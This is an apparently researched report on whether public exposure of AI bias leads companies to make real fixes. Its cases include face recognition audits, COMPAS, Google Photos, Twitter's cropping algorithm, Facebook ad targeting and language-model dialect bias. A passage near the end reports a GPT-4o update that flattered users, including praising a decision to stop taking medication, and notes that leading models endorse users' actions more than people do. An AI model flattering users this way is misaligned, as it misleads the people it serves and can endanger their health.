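Microsoft's repair seems to have removed a cause of the bias. The company balanced its software's training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). The improvement also lasted at least until October 2019. The remaining requirement for a substantive fix is that it should cover closely related cases.

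*Saving Face* tested this by running the same companies' software on other facial analysis tasks. The table gives the percentage-point difference in accuracy between the groups on which each product did best and worst.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guess age to within eight years | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Name the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
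| Detect a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost eliminated the gap the auditors had publicised, but each had a gap of about 29 points in guessing age. Darker-skinned women again fared worst. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to improve only on the tasks that auditors test publicly.

The evidence is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Age is harder to estimate than gender, and Microsoft's software, the most accurate of the three, was right about age only 74% of the time. Nobody had measured the age gap before the first audit, so it may once have been larger. Clarifai's smaller gap doesn't reflect well on the company, because its software estimated age correctly only 55% of the time. Even so, a customer who had read that Microsoft had fixed its racial bias would have been badly misled about the product's age estimates.

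A narrow audit can also lead a company to improve a product it should not sell. Software that recognises only men and women cannot classify some people correctly, however accurate it becomes. Raji and colleagues point to transgender Uber drivers who could not start work because a facial check locked them out of their accounts, a problem that equal error rates for darker- and lighter-skinned women would not have solved.

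Accuracy scores also don't reflect some of the choices behind a product. Each of the three companies offered software that names celebrities, and Raji and colleagues tried to find out whom it could recognise. About 74% of the celebrities on Clarifai's list were white, compared with 37% in a dataset that Microsoft had released. Amazon did not publish a list, so the researchers could not check its software.

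These limits also matter for regulation. By 2019 several American bills and their supporting memos recommended using the results of such audits to decide whether face software should be allowed. Raji and colleagues warned against treating an audit as a safety certificate. A company that must pass a known test has the same reason to prepare only for that test as one that wants to avoid a bad headline. The researchers recommended that auditors also examine how a company collects data and how it tests and documents its products. They cited tax enforcement in Australia and Malaysia, where companies became more compliant after auditors began checking their internal procedures as well as their accounts.

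### Recognising a person

Neither Gender Shades nor its follow-up tested face recognition, the face software task that poses the greatest danger. Face recognition compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. If it matches photographs of two different people, an error called a false positive, police may arrest the wrong person. A false negative, the failure to match two photographs of the same person, may mean that a traveller has to try the passport gate again.

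Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured false negatives and false positives for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the high-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

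The gaps were avoidable, since some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Several algorithms from China also had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, probably because their developers trained them on more of these faces.

NIST still runs these tests. For its public comparison, it sets each algorithm's threshold, the similarity score above which two faces count as a match, so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall. It then compares false match rates across groups, pairing people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains. The Federation of American Scientists analysed the March 2025 results and found that the most accurate algorithm wrongly matched two Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 in about 1 in 15,000 comparisons,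 and two West African women over 65 in about 1 in 50.

That comparison uses the two most extreme groups, and the estimates for small groups are unreliable, so the averages are a better guide. Among the ten most accurate algorithms, the false positive rate for West Africans was about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, and the rate for women was about 4.6 times the rate for men. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) still presented similar results in June 2026. One algorithm wrongly matched pairs of young men from Poland in about one in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs from Ghana in about one in 1,550.

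Facial recognition error rates have fallen much faster than the gaps between groups have narrowed. Between 2020 and 2025, the best error rate in NIST's test of matching two good photographs fell by a factor of three. A more accurate algorithm lets its owner set a stricter threshold without missing more true matches, which reduces false matches for everyone. But if the false match rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 for one group, and from 20 in 1,000 to 20 in 10,000 for another, people in the second group still face 20 times the risk.

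Whether the ratio matters depends on how people use the software. If errors are very rare for every group, the ratio makes little difference to someone unlocking a phone. Police often search with blurred images from security cameras, where errors are far more common. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, mostly of Black people. In one case, police arrested Christopher Gatlin after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded man, and then steered the crime's victim towards identifying him. He spent 17 months in jail. Better software might have prevented this. Better police work would have too, but developers can't provide that by correcting their products.

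NIST's results show that fixing the publicised fault in how a few products guessed gender left a closely related and more dangerous fault, in recognising people, in place across much of the industry. Because the two tasks are different, the results do not show that IBM, Microsoft or Amazon failed to keep their repairs.

### Amazon disputes the findings

Amazon had already disputed one test of its facial recognition software, Rekognition, before Raji and Buolamwini published. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the software to compare members of Congress with police mugshots. It wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, which suited tasks such as finding celebrities on social media, whereas the company recommended 99% for police work. It also said that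 the mugshots might have included too many people of colour, which would produce more false matches for members of Congress who looked like them.

Both objections were reasonable, since a stricter threshold does reduce false matches and the make-up of a database does affect who gets wrongly matched. But Amazon had chosen the default threshold, and a police officer who never changed it would have got the same results as the ACLU. The ACLU answered that the product was dangerous if it was inaccurate as supplied.

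When Raji and Buolamwini's results appeared in January 2019, Amazon objected that they had tested an outdated version, and that guessing gender was a different task from recognising a person. Amazon was right about the second point, and Grother and colleagues later made the same complaint about how people cited the two gender audits. But if Amazon meant that recognition had no similar demographic disparities, it was wrong, as NIST's results for the industry showed 11 months later. NIST's tests are voluntary, so a company can avoid them.

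In June 2019, Joy Buolamwini told a House committee that she had experienced "corporate hostility" for publishing research on bias in an existing AI product (Buolamwini, 2019, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*). She did not name the company in that passage. Such hostility may deter researchers who have no university or campaign group to support them.

By October 2019, however, Amazon had released a new version of its software, which guessed the gender of darker-skinned women almost as accurately as it guessed other people's. A company can fix a fault while publicly disputing the finding. Counting apologies would therefore understate how often publishing an audit leads to a fix, and relying on announcements would have overstated what IBM had achieved.

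### The withdrawals of June 2020

Improving the products did not satisfy people who opposed any police use of facial recognition. In June 2020, within days of one another, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law regulating it. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely.

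The audits contributed to these decisions. Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling face recognition to the police had cited Gender Shades, as had Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to federal agencies. But Amazon had known about its own error rates for 17 months and kept selling. The new factor in the spring of 2020 was the spread of protests against police racism across the country after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd.

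The companies also had reason to expect legislation. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had already banned their own agencies from using the technology, and members of Congress had introduced several bills. Amazon said it hoped the year's pause would give Congress time to pass suitable rules, and Microsoft made its promise conditional on a law. The protests, the audits and the threat of law all gave the companies reason to make these commitments, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The timing suggests that the audits alone would not have been enough.

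The withdrawals show more self-restraint than the accuracy fixes do, because the companies gave up customers. The loss may not have been large, since police departments were a small market for companies of this size and selling to them had become embarrassing. The promises were also narrower than a reader of the headlines might have assumed. In 2023 IBM won a contract worth about £55 million to build the British government a biometric system that included facial recognition. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment, which had concerned general-purpose products and uses such as mass surveillance.

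Police in the United States could also buy face recognition from other companies. About 10% of American police departments use it, and one of their most widely used suppliers is Clearview, which says it has collected more than 70 billion images from the internet. Clearview had not promised to stop selling to police. When three famous companies leave the market and the specialists stay, the people police search for are little better protected. A ban would have applied to every supplier, but only in the places that passed one. San Francisco's ban, for example, does not apply to police in Missouri, where Gatlin was arrested.

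### From findings to research

Gender Shades has greatly influenced researchers. It had more than 3,400 citations by its fifth anniversary, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Buolamwini founded that organisation, but anyone can check a citation count. The count measures attention, some of which was careless. Grother and colleagues complain that people widely cited the gender audits as evidence against face recognition, which the audits had not tested.

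The complaint led to useful work. Grother and colleagues say that the audits were part of the reason for NIST's 2019 study, which set out to measure "analogous effects" in face recognition. NIST's test was much larger and more permanent than the audit two researchers had run with 1,270 portraits. Unlike any university, NIST had millions of government photographs that companies had never seen and so could not tune their products to, and it had enough standing for 99 developers to submit their algorithms.

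This is also the clearest way the research has reached products. The chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that NIST's results had helped it find and reduce differences between racial groups. He also said that the differences in practice were only about 1.5 to 1, far below NIST's figures. His company has a stake in these claims, but the Federation also compared successive algorithms from the same companies. It found that some companies had greatly reduced bias, in both absolute and relative terms, within two or three years of their first evaluation. Others had not reduced the ratio between groups, and a few had made it worse.

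Some companies now compete on fairness. In Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, the French company Idemia says NIST's test showed its algorithm to be more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors. Idemia presumably advertises this because it thinks customers care. NIST found in 2022 that bias had declined as developers worked on it, but had trouble measuring by how much, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. The error rates of dozens of groups can be combined into one number in different ways, so a company can quote whichever number favours it.

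Even the neglected problem of age has begun to improve. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that the newest age-estimation algorithms have smaller differences between groups. This progress came more than six years after *Saving Face*, from companies such as Dermalog and Innovatrics that *Saving Face* did not test. Shops and websites now want such software to check customers' ages, and that demand, along with regular testing by NIST, probably explains more of the progress than one academic paper does.

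NIST cannot make a company improve. Taking part in its tests is free and voluntary, and a good result is not a licence to sell. But the tests correct two weaknesses of the original audits by covering most of the industry and running continuously. A government can therefore make public scrutiny more effective without imposing any duty on developers, as long as it pays for the testing.

### Documents and datasets

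Buolamwini and Gebru had also asked companies to report how well their products worked for each group of people. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru and Raji, proposed a standard way to do so, the model card. This short document explains what a model is for, how its developer tested it and how its performance varies between groups. Gebru and others proposed a similar document for datasets, the datasheet.

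AI developers now routinely publish model cards or longer versions of them. No law required this at first, so it is one of the better examples of research changing what companies do voluntarily. But a developer can report only the tests it has run. Google publishes model cards for Gemma, but the bias in Gemma's summaries was not known until Rickman's study revealed it.

Researchers and companies also tried to build fairer collections of faces, which created a new problem of consent. IBM responded to Gender Shades with Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to represent people more evenly. The images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where the photographers had allowed others to reuse them. Neither the photographers nor the people pictured had agreed to the images being used to train face recognition, and some of the people pictured later sued under an Illinois privacy law.

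Raji and colleagues describe a conflict between privacy and representation. To test a product on a group that earlier datasets left out, someone has to collect more pictures of that group, whose members may already have good reason to fear surveillance. One way to address this is to ask people for permission and pay them. Facebook did this for Casual Conversations, a 2021 dataset of videos of about 3,000 people who gave their own age and gender. Companies had copied pictures because that costs much less than asking and paying people.

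Balanced data is also hard to make. One dataset, BUPT-Balancedface, included equal numbers of white, Indian, East Asian and African faces. Other researchers noticed that the Indian and East Asian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures, a difference that could also bias a product. In some experiments, software trained on balanced data still worked better for some groups than for others. Microsoft's quick success with gender may have made the rest of the problem look easier than it is.

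### Research without a repair

In 2016, two years before Gender Shades, ProPublica published an audit that led to a great deal of research but no comparable fix. It examined COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. ProPublica's journalists obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they reoffended over the next two years. The program had rated about 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend.

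Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the finding. It argued that the program was fair because a given score meant roughly the same thing for everyone. Black and white defendants rated as high risk went on to reoffend at similar rates.

Both sides had their figures right, and researchers soon proved why. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published one proof in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova published another shortly afterwards. Chouldechova's argument comes down to a short equation. Let b be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and s the share of reoffenders whom the program rates high risk. The share of harmless people whom it wrongly rates high risk is then

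b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × s

If v and s are the same for two groups but b is different, the share of people wrongly rated high risk must be different too.

Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, the program rates 60% of the reoffenders high risk, and 60% of the people it rates high risk reoffend. In the first group, it rates 50 people high risk, including 20 who do not reoffend, which is 40% of the 50 people who do not reoffend. In the second group, it rates 20 people high risk, including 8 who do not reoffend, which is only 10% of the 80 people who do not reoffend. The program meets Northpointe's standard but fails ProPublica's badly. It could meet every standard at once only if it predicted perfectly or if both groups reoffended at the same rate.

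These proofs helped turn algorithmic fairness into a large field of research, and some of that work led to practical tools. In 2018, IBM released a free software library for measuring and reducing bias, with the COMPAS data as one of its examples. But the research did not establish which standard Northpointe should choose, and it gave the company a respectable reason to leave its program unchanged. A public finding can therefore prompt a lot of research without helping the people it was about.

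The two cases differ mainly in what the seller would have had to give up to fix its product. Microsoft could make its software better for darker-skinned women without making it worse for anyone, and customers were glad to have a more accurate product. Northpointe could have equalised the rate of false alarms only by giving up the standard it had used to defend its product, and the defendants harmed by the errors were not its customers. Someone had to decide whether a court should accept more false alarms among Black defendants in return for scores that meant the same for everyone, and neither a company's engineers nor its critics had the authority to make that decision about justice.

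## How often public exposure leads to a fix, and how deep the fixes go

Gender Shades led to real repairs and the COMPAS audit did not, but both are famous cases, which are a poor guide to what usually happens. The broadest count, by Xiao and colleagues, covers 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI harms that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. Those responsible made a public statement in 51% of the incidents. There was a design change in 10.6%, compensation in 6%, and a discontinued product or feature in 4%.

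A statement could be an apology, a promise or a denial. When critics accused the start-up Moodbeam of monitoring workers' emotions, for example, the company defended its product as a way to support remote workers.

### What companies and regulators did

The table gives the percentage of all 1,060 incidents in which AI companies or public authorities took each action.

| Action | AI companies (%) | Regulators and other government bodies (%) |
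|---|---|---|
| Public statement | 46.1 | 0.3 |
| Investigation | 6.8 | 20.8 |
| Design change | 10.3 | 0.8 |
| Removal of content or product recall | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| Compensation | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuation | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Change of law or internal policy | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Fine, criminal charge or other penalty | 1.1 | 9.5 |

Companies made nearly all the changes to products, as expected, since outsiders can rarely rewrite a company's software. Regulators carried out three times as many investigations as companies did and imposed most of the penalties. The count doesn't show why each party acted, and some of the companies' actions were responses to regulators rather than self-correction. For example, Tesla recalled about 50,000 vehicles and dropped a driving mode called "Assertive" after regulators raised safety concerns.

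The true rate of voluntary repair could be higher or lower than these figures suggest. Journalists tend to report dramatic harms, and companies are probably more likely to act on those than on unpublicized ones. But companies repair some faults without telling anyone, and a collection of news reports misses those repairs. Some incidents involved no obviously faulty product. In one, police arrested a Massachusetts man who had used AI tools to make fake nude images of his victim and to impersonate her through chatbots.

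Xiao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to classify the incidents. On a sample of 200 that people had also classified, it was right about what happened 87% of the time and about who did it 79%, so the comparison between companies and regulators is less reliable than the totals. Errors distort the counts of rare actions most. If the model wrongly reported a design change in 5% of the incidents that had none, about 50 of the 112 design changes it counted would be false. The evidence supports no figure for design changes more precise than "roughly one in ten", and even a design change may be a surface fix.

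### What companies admit

The AI Incident Database, a similar collection, was inspired by aviation, where investigators publish what went wrong so that other airlines can avoid it. In 2023 its editors began tagging official responses from the companies involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and found tagged responses to only 48. Most of the tagged reports contained material such as a victim's reaction or a quote that a journalist had obtained from a spokesman. Only five were official statements that a developer or user of the system had volunteered, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a security company's report on a robot that had collided with a toddler. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they had learned or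 would do differently.

Richards and colleagues also concluded that companies were no more accountable when it was clear who was responsible. The same organisation had built and run the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. However, the editors had also tagged parents' and politicians' reactions to anonymous deepfakes as responses, even though no known company could have responded in those cases. Without the incidents in which the system's developer and user were both unknown, the two shares become about 50% and 47%. Clear responsibility therefore seems to have made little difference, although 48 incidents are too few to be sure.

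Companies listed on American stock exchanges have a stronger reason to be frank, because they must warn investors about material risks and can be liable for misleading them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved from before and after each incident. In half the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Only 23 incidents, about 1%, led a company to revise its warning to mention the particular technology, product or harm. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

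These filings show only what companies disclose, and a company can fix a biased product without telling its shareholders. They are still useful evidence of which harms companies expect to pay for. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. This pattern fits Wheeler and Baer's complaint that companies push costs onto society.

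Companies now warn about the risk of bias much more often. Before 2024, they failed to disclose the relevant risk in 85% of incidents in which AI stereotyped or demeaned a group of people. Since then, that share has fallen to 3%. But individual incidents rarely prompt a warning. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 82 discrimination incidents where the company had not already disclosed the risk, and found that the company disclosed it in its next filing in only one case.

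### Which critics get results

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic audits and examples of audits by journalists, campaigners, government agencies, law firms and consultants. They found that journalists' audits had the greatest effect. Journalists' work helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities when allocating liver transplants. Campaigners often got results through the courts. In Idaho, the ACLU won an order that stopped an algorithm from cutting benefits for people with developmental disabilities.

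The effect of academic audits was often unclear. About a third of the abstracts of academic product audits mentioned bias, but only 14% mentioned accountability, and few researchers demanded a particular change. Audits had more effect when they named a company and made specific demands. A company that commissions an audit can limit what it covers. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, chose the scope when it hired a consultancy to audit one of its tests. HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces only after campaigners had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

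The comparison between academic and journalistic audits is a little unfair to academics, because Birhane and colleagues searched widely for academic audits but for journalism examined ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most successful outlets. Several of the best results also came from a court or regulator, so they are better evidence that exposure can start a legal process than that companies correct themselves.

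Ordinary users can force changes too. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) examines four cases in which Twitter users investigated an algorithm together. At least three led to some change, but the researchers had chosen prominent cases, so this success rate is not typical. Sharing other people's evidence and expressing anger seemed especially important in getting a response. Problems that are hard to show in a picture may therefore be less likely to get one, and the women whose needs Gemma played down could not have started such a campaign.

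Public anger also does not always mean that a company is at fault. In one of the four cases, users alleged that Apple's credit card gave wives much lower limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination.

### Removing the embarrassing example

In 2015 software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem. Eight years later, New York Times reporters tested the app with 44 images (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023). The app found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, chimpanzees, baboons, orangutans or monkeys.

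Two former employees said Google had trained the system on too few pictures of Black people and had asked too few employees to test it before release. Google said it had since made its image collections more diverse, so it may have dealt with the cause. Nobody outside the company could check, because the label never came back. A spokesman said the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

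Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". Few people need to search for gorillas, and with billions of users even a very rare mistake will hurt someone. This is a good argument for a temporary surface fix, but it is less persuasive after eight years, when the block also hid whether Google had solved the problem.

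Google later found a similar fault in its Nest security camera, which mistook some Black people for animals. According to someone who worked there at the time, the company caught the fault in internal testing and fixed it before users had the feature. Better testing protected this second product, which blocking a word in Google Photos had not done. Incident databases can't count successes like this because nothing went wrong in public.

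Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates, and The New York Times concluded that Apple appeared to have disabled the search. If so, Apple learned from Google's scandal but copied the superficial fix. Google Photos still blocks some search terms. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* reported that users could not search their own photographs for "cannabis", even where it is legal.

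Image search offers a better test of depth, because anyone can vary the words. *Who's a CEO?* (Langston, 2015) reported that women made up 11% of the people in Google's top 100 images for "CEO" in 2015, compared with 27% of American chief executives. The finding drew a lot of attention, and the results for "CEO" became more balanced. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), Feng and Shah added a country's name to the search. Shah told the University of Washington that his team had wondered whether the bias "had only been fixed on the surface". On both Google and Bing, "CEO United States" returned almost only men, and "CEO UK" returned only men. Even "chief executive officer" gave a different proportion of women from "CEO".

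Feng and Shah could not see how Google had changed its results. Adding "United States" to the search may favour pages about the largest American companies, whose leaders are mostly men, so the difference in results does not prove that Google adjusted one popular search by hand. Even so, the fix did not cover closely related searches, as a substantive fix must.

The researchers also showed that a more general repair was possible. Their best method works down the list of images and compares the proportion of women so far with the proportion in the occupation. If 27% of chief executives are women but only one of the first ten pictures shows a woman, the next picture of a woman moves up to eleventh place. They scored bias as the gap between the gender balance of the results and that of the occupation, with zero as a perfect match. For "CEO United States", the method cut the score from 0.172 to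 0.021, but for primary school teachers the score fell only from 0.135 to 0.100. The method also requires gender labels for the people in the pictures, which software often gets wrong.

### Removing the cause

Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias in Optum's health-care algorithm to its use of cost as a stand-in for need, which engineers could change. After the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. When the researchers and the developer changed the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

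The company deserves credit for checking the result on its own data and working on a solution. But the 84% figure comes from a trial, not from hospitals. The researchers said they hoped to include the improvement in a later version, and there seems to be no published test of the version hospitals received. Similar software from other companies and public bodies also needed checking. Obermeyer and colleagues cited industry estimates that such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

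Twitter's repair is easier to confirm. The site used an algorithm to crop large photographs to the part people were most likely to look at. In September 2020 a doctoral student, Colin Madland, noticed that it kept choosing his face over that of a Black colleague. Other users ran their own experiments, some by posting tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other. The algorithm seemed to choose McConnell whichever end he was at. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that Twitter had said it tested the system for bias before using it. Its testers had not anticipated how people would use the system.

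Twitter apologised, and its researchers ran a larger test of the photo-cropping algorithm. They found a modest preference for white people over Black people, about 4 percentage points from equal treatment, and a larger one for women over men, about 8 points. In May 2021 the company stopped using the algorithm to crop photographs and let users see how a picture would look before they posted it. It then published the code and offered prizes to outsiders who could find other harms. The winner showed that the algorithm also favoured faces that looked younger and slimmer. Removing the algorithm had also dealt with these biases, some of which nobody had noticed when Twitter made the decision.

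In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed nearly all of the team that had studied the algorithm. This did not undo the fix, because Twitter had already stopped using the algorithm. But the company lost the people most likely to investigate its next biased system, and no law required it to keep them.

OpenAI acted much faster when an update to GPT-4o, fully released on 25 April 2025, made the model excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication, and on 28 April the company began restoring the previous version. In a later explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. Some of its testers had felt the model was slightly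 off, but the company released it because measurements and user trials looked good. It promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

Restoring the old version removed the new fault completely, but the old version also flattered people. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattering answers had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on a test designed to provoke them. The wider industry still had the problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The study's participants also preferred flattering answers and trusted them more, so a company that removes the flattery may make its product less popular.

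### Prejudice against a dialect

Language models that describe Black people favorably can still be biased against speakers of African American English. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models text in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked them to judge the speaker. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models convicted these speakers 69% of the time, compared with 62% for speakers of standard English, and chose a death sentence over life imprisonment 28% of the time, compared with 23%.

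Developers had already trained their models to avoid openly racist statements. When researchers named a racial group, newer models such as GPT-4 described it favourably, but their responses to African American English were as negative as those of older models. The training had fixed the kind of racism that a user would recognise and post online.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found a related weakness in more than 24,000 answers from two models, one from Google and one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models refused more often when users said they were Black. When the request was written in African American English instead, the models almost never refused, but their answers on sensitive subjects were more negative. The safety training seemed to react to explicit words about identity. Dialect speakers therefore got more help but less protection in this test, unlike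 the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues measured. The researchers wrote the dialect requests themselves, with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on 17,479 tweets from real accounts. Each model received the beginning of a tweet in African American English and chose between two continuations. All six tended to prefer standard English, most strongly with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The test measured the models' predictions about how people write, not their job recommendations. Both studies from 2026 used models that anyone can download, so they do not establish how the leading commercial models behave.

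This fault would be harder to remove than Twitter's because it has several causes, and correcting one would leave the others in place. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it. They also cite a 2025 study which found that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, often scored African American English lower.

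*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* proposes a repair that needs no retraining. The method compares a model's internal activity when it reads the same sentence in each dialect, averages the difference across sentences, and adds a little of it back while the model is working. This moved the models about twice as far towards matching the user's dialect as the best alternative did. It is less certain that users would welcome this, since earlier research found that Black users want to choose when a model uses African American English. The repair might also leave the models' judgements about jobs and crimes unchanged.

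### How software companies respond to security flaws

Computer security has a much longer record of public exposure than AI does. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied how quickly companies repaired flaws in their software. Much of the data came from CERT, a coordinating centre that told companies about flaws privately and usually published them after 45 days. Once a flaw was public, a company that had not yet repaired it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

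Suppose a company has a 2% chance of releasing a patch each day while a flaw is secret. Half of all flaws would be patched within about 34 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 5%, half would be patched within about 14 days. The real effect may be larger, because companies that knew CERT would publish had a reason to start work early. Companies also acted faster on more severe flaws, so they were not responding to publicity alone.

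This is the best statistical evidence that exposure speeds up repairs, but AI bias differs from a security flaw in three ways. Criminals can use a published flaw to attack the company's customers, who will demand a patch, whereas bias often harms people who are not customers. An engineer can check a patch by trying the attack again, while checking for bias may take hundreds of comparisons like Rickman's. Finally, CERT tracked each security flaw and set a deadline, but Gender Shades had to arrange its own, and most people who discover bias have nobody to do this for them.

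Arora and colleagues measured how soon a patch appeared but not how well it worked. In AI, how quickly a company responds is a poor guide to how thoroughly it fixes the problem. Google blocked the gorilla label almost immediately, and IBM responded to Gender Shades faster than any other company but made the weakest repair. Twitter's more thorough fix, removing its cropping algorithm, took eight months.

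### Why some fixes go deeper

The amount of publicity does not explain which companies made substantive fixes, since few AI faults have been as notorious as the gorilla label, and Google's fix was still narrow. What the company removed matters more. Twitter removed the system that was making the choice, while Google removed only one of the answers its system could give, so other flaws in its image recognition could still cause harm under another label.

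A fault is also easier to fix when it has one cause that the company controls. Optum's software was set to predict the wrong thing, and OpenAI could return to the version it had used a few days earlier. Developers can't fix dialect bias by restoring an earlier language model, because there may never have been one that treated dialects equally.

The substantive fixes also did little harm to the companies' business. Twitter's users did not need an algorithm to crop their pictures, and a health-care program that identifies sick patients better is easier to sell. OpenAI withdrew an update but kept its product. A company that had to retrain a large model, or make it less pleasant to use, would have more reason to fix only the reported example.

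Finally, outsiders need to be able to test cases that the company did not expect. Feng and Shah exposed the weakness of the "CEO" fix by adding two words to a search, which anyone could have done. Hospital patients cannot run the software that ranks them. A repair to that software worked in a trial on millions of records, but patients have to trust that the company installed it.

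## Two cases in which voluntary fixes came before legal pressure

A court can make a company prove that it has put a fix in place. The cases of Facebook's adverts and Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, show the difference this makes. In each case, journalists or users exposed a fault, the company changed its product before anyone ordered it to, and the authorities then took up the same fault. Both companies acted under some legal pressure, because officials began asking questions soon after the first reports.

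### Facebook's housing, job and credit adverts

In October 2016 ProPublica bought an advert in Facebook's housing category, aimed at people looking for a home, and asked Facebook to hide it from anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it 15 minutes later, according to ProPublica's *Facebook lets advertisers exclude users by race*. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing adverts that indicate a racial preference, and federal law has a similar rule for job adverts. Facebook replied that its policies already banned discrimination, and that "Ethnic Affinity" was not the same as race because the company inferred it from the pages a person had liked. But the option could still keep Black people from seeing housing adverts.

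Facebook went further after the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Act, began examining its practices. By 11 November it had said that advertisers could no longer use ethnicity as a filter for housing, job or credit adverts, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). In February 2017 it announced an automated system to catch such adverts. It also said that advertisers in these categories who chose their audience in other ways would have to certify that they were obeying the law.

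In November 2017 ProPublica bought the same advert again, along with dozens of others that excluded groups such as Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every one, nearly all within three minutes, and never asked for a certificate. The only changes ProPublica could find were that Facebook had renamed "Ethnic Affinity" as "Multicultural Affinity" and moved it from the "Demographics" menu to the "Behaviors" menu.

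Facebook blamed a "technical failure" and said its system had flagged millions of other adverts. If the system had been catching even one discriminatory advert in five, the chance that 24 in a row would get through was about 0.5% (0.8²⁴ ≈ 0.005). A single breakdown could have let them all through, as Facebook claimed, but in that case the company had failed to notice that its main safeguard was not working.

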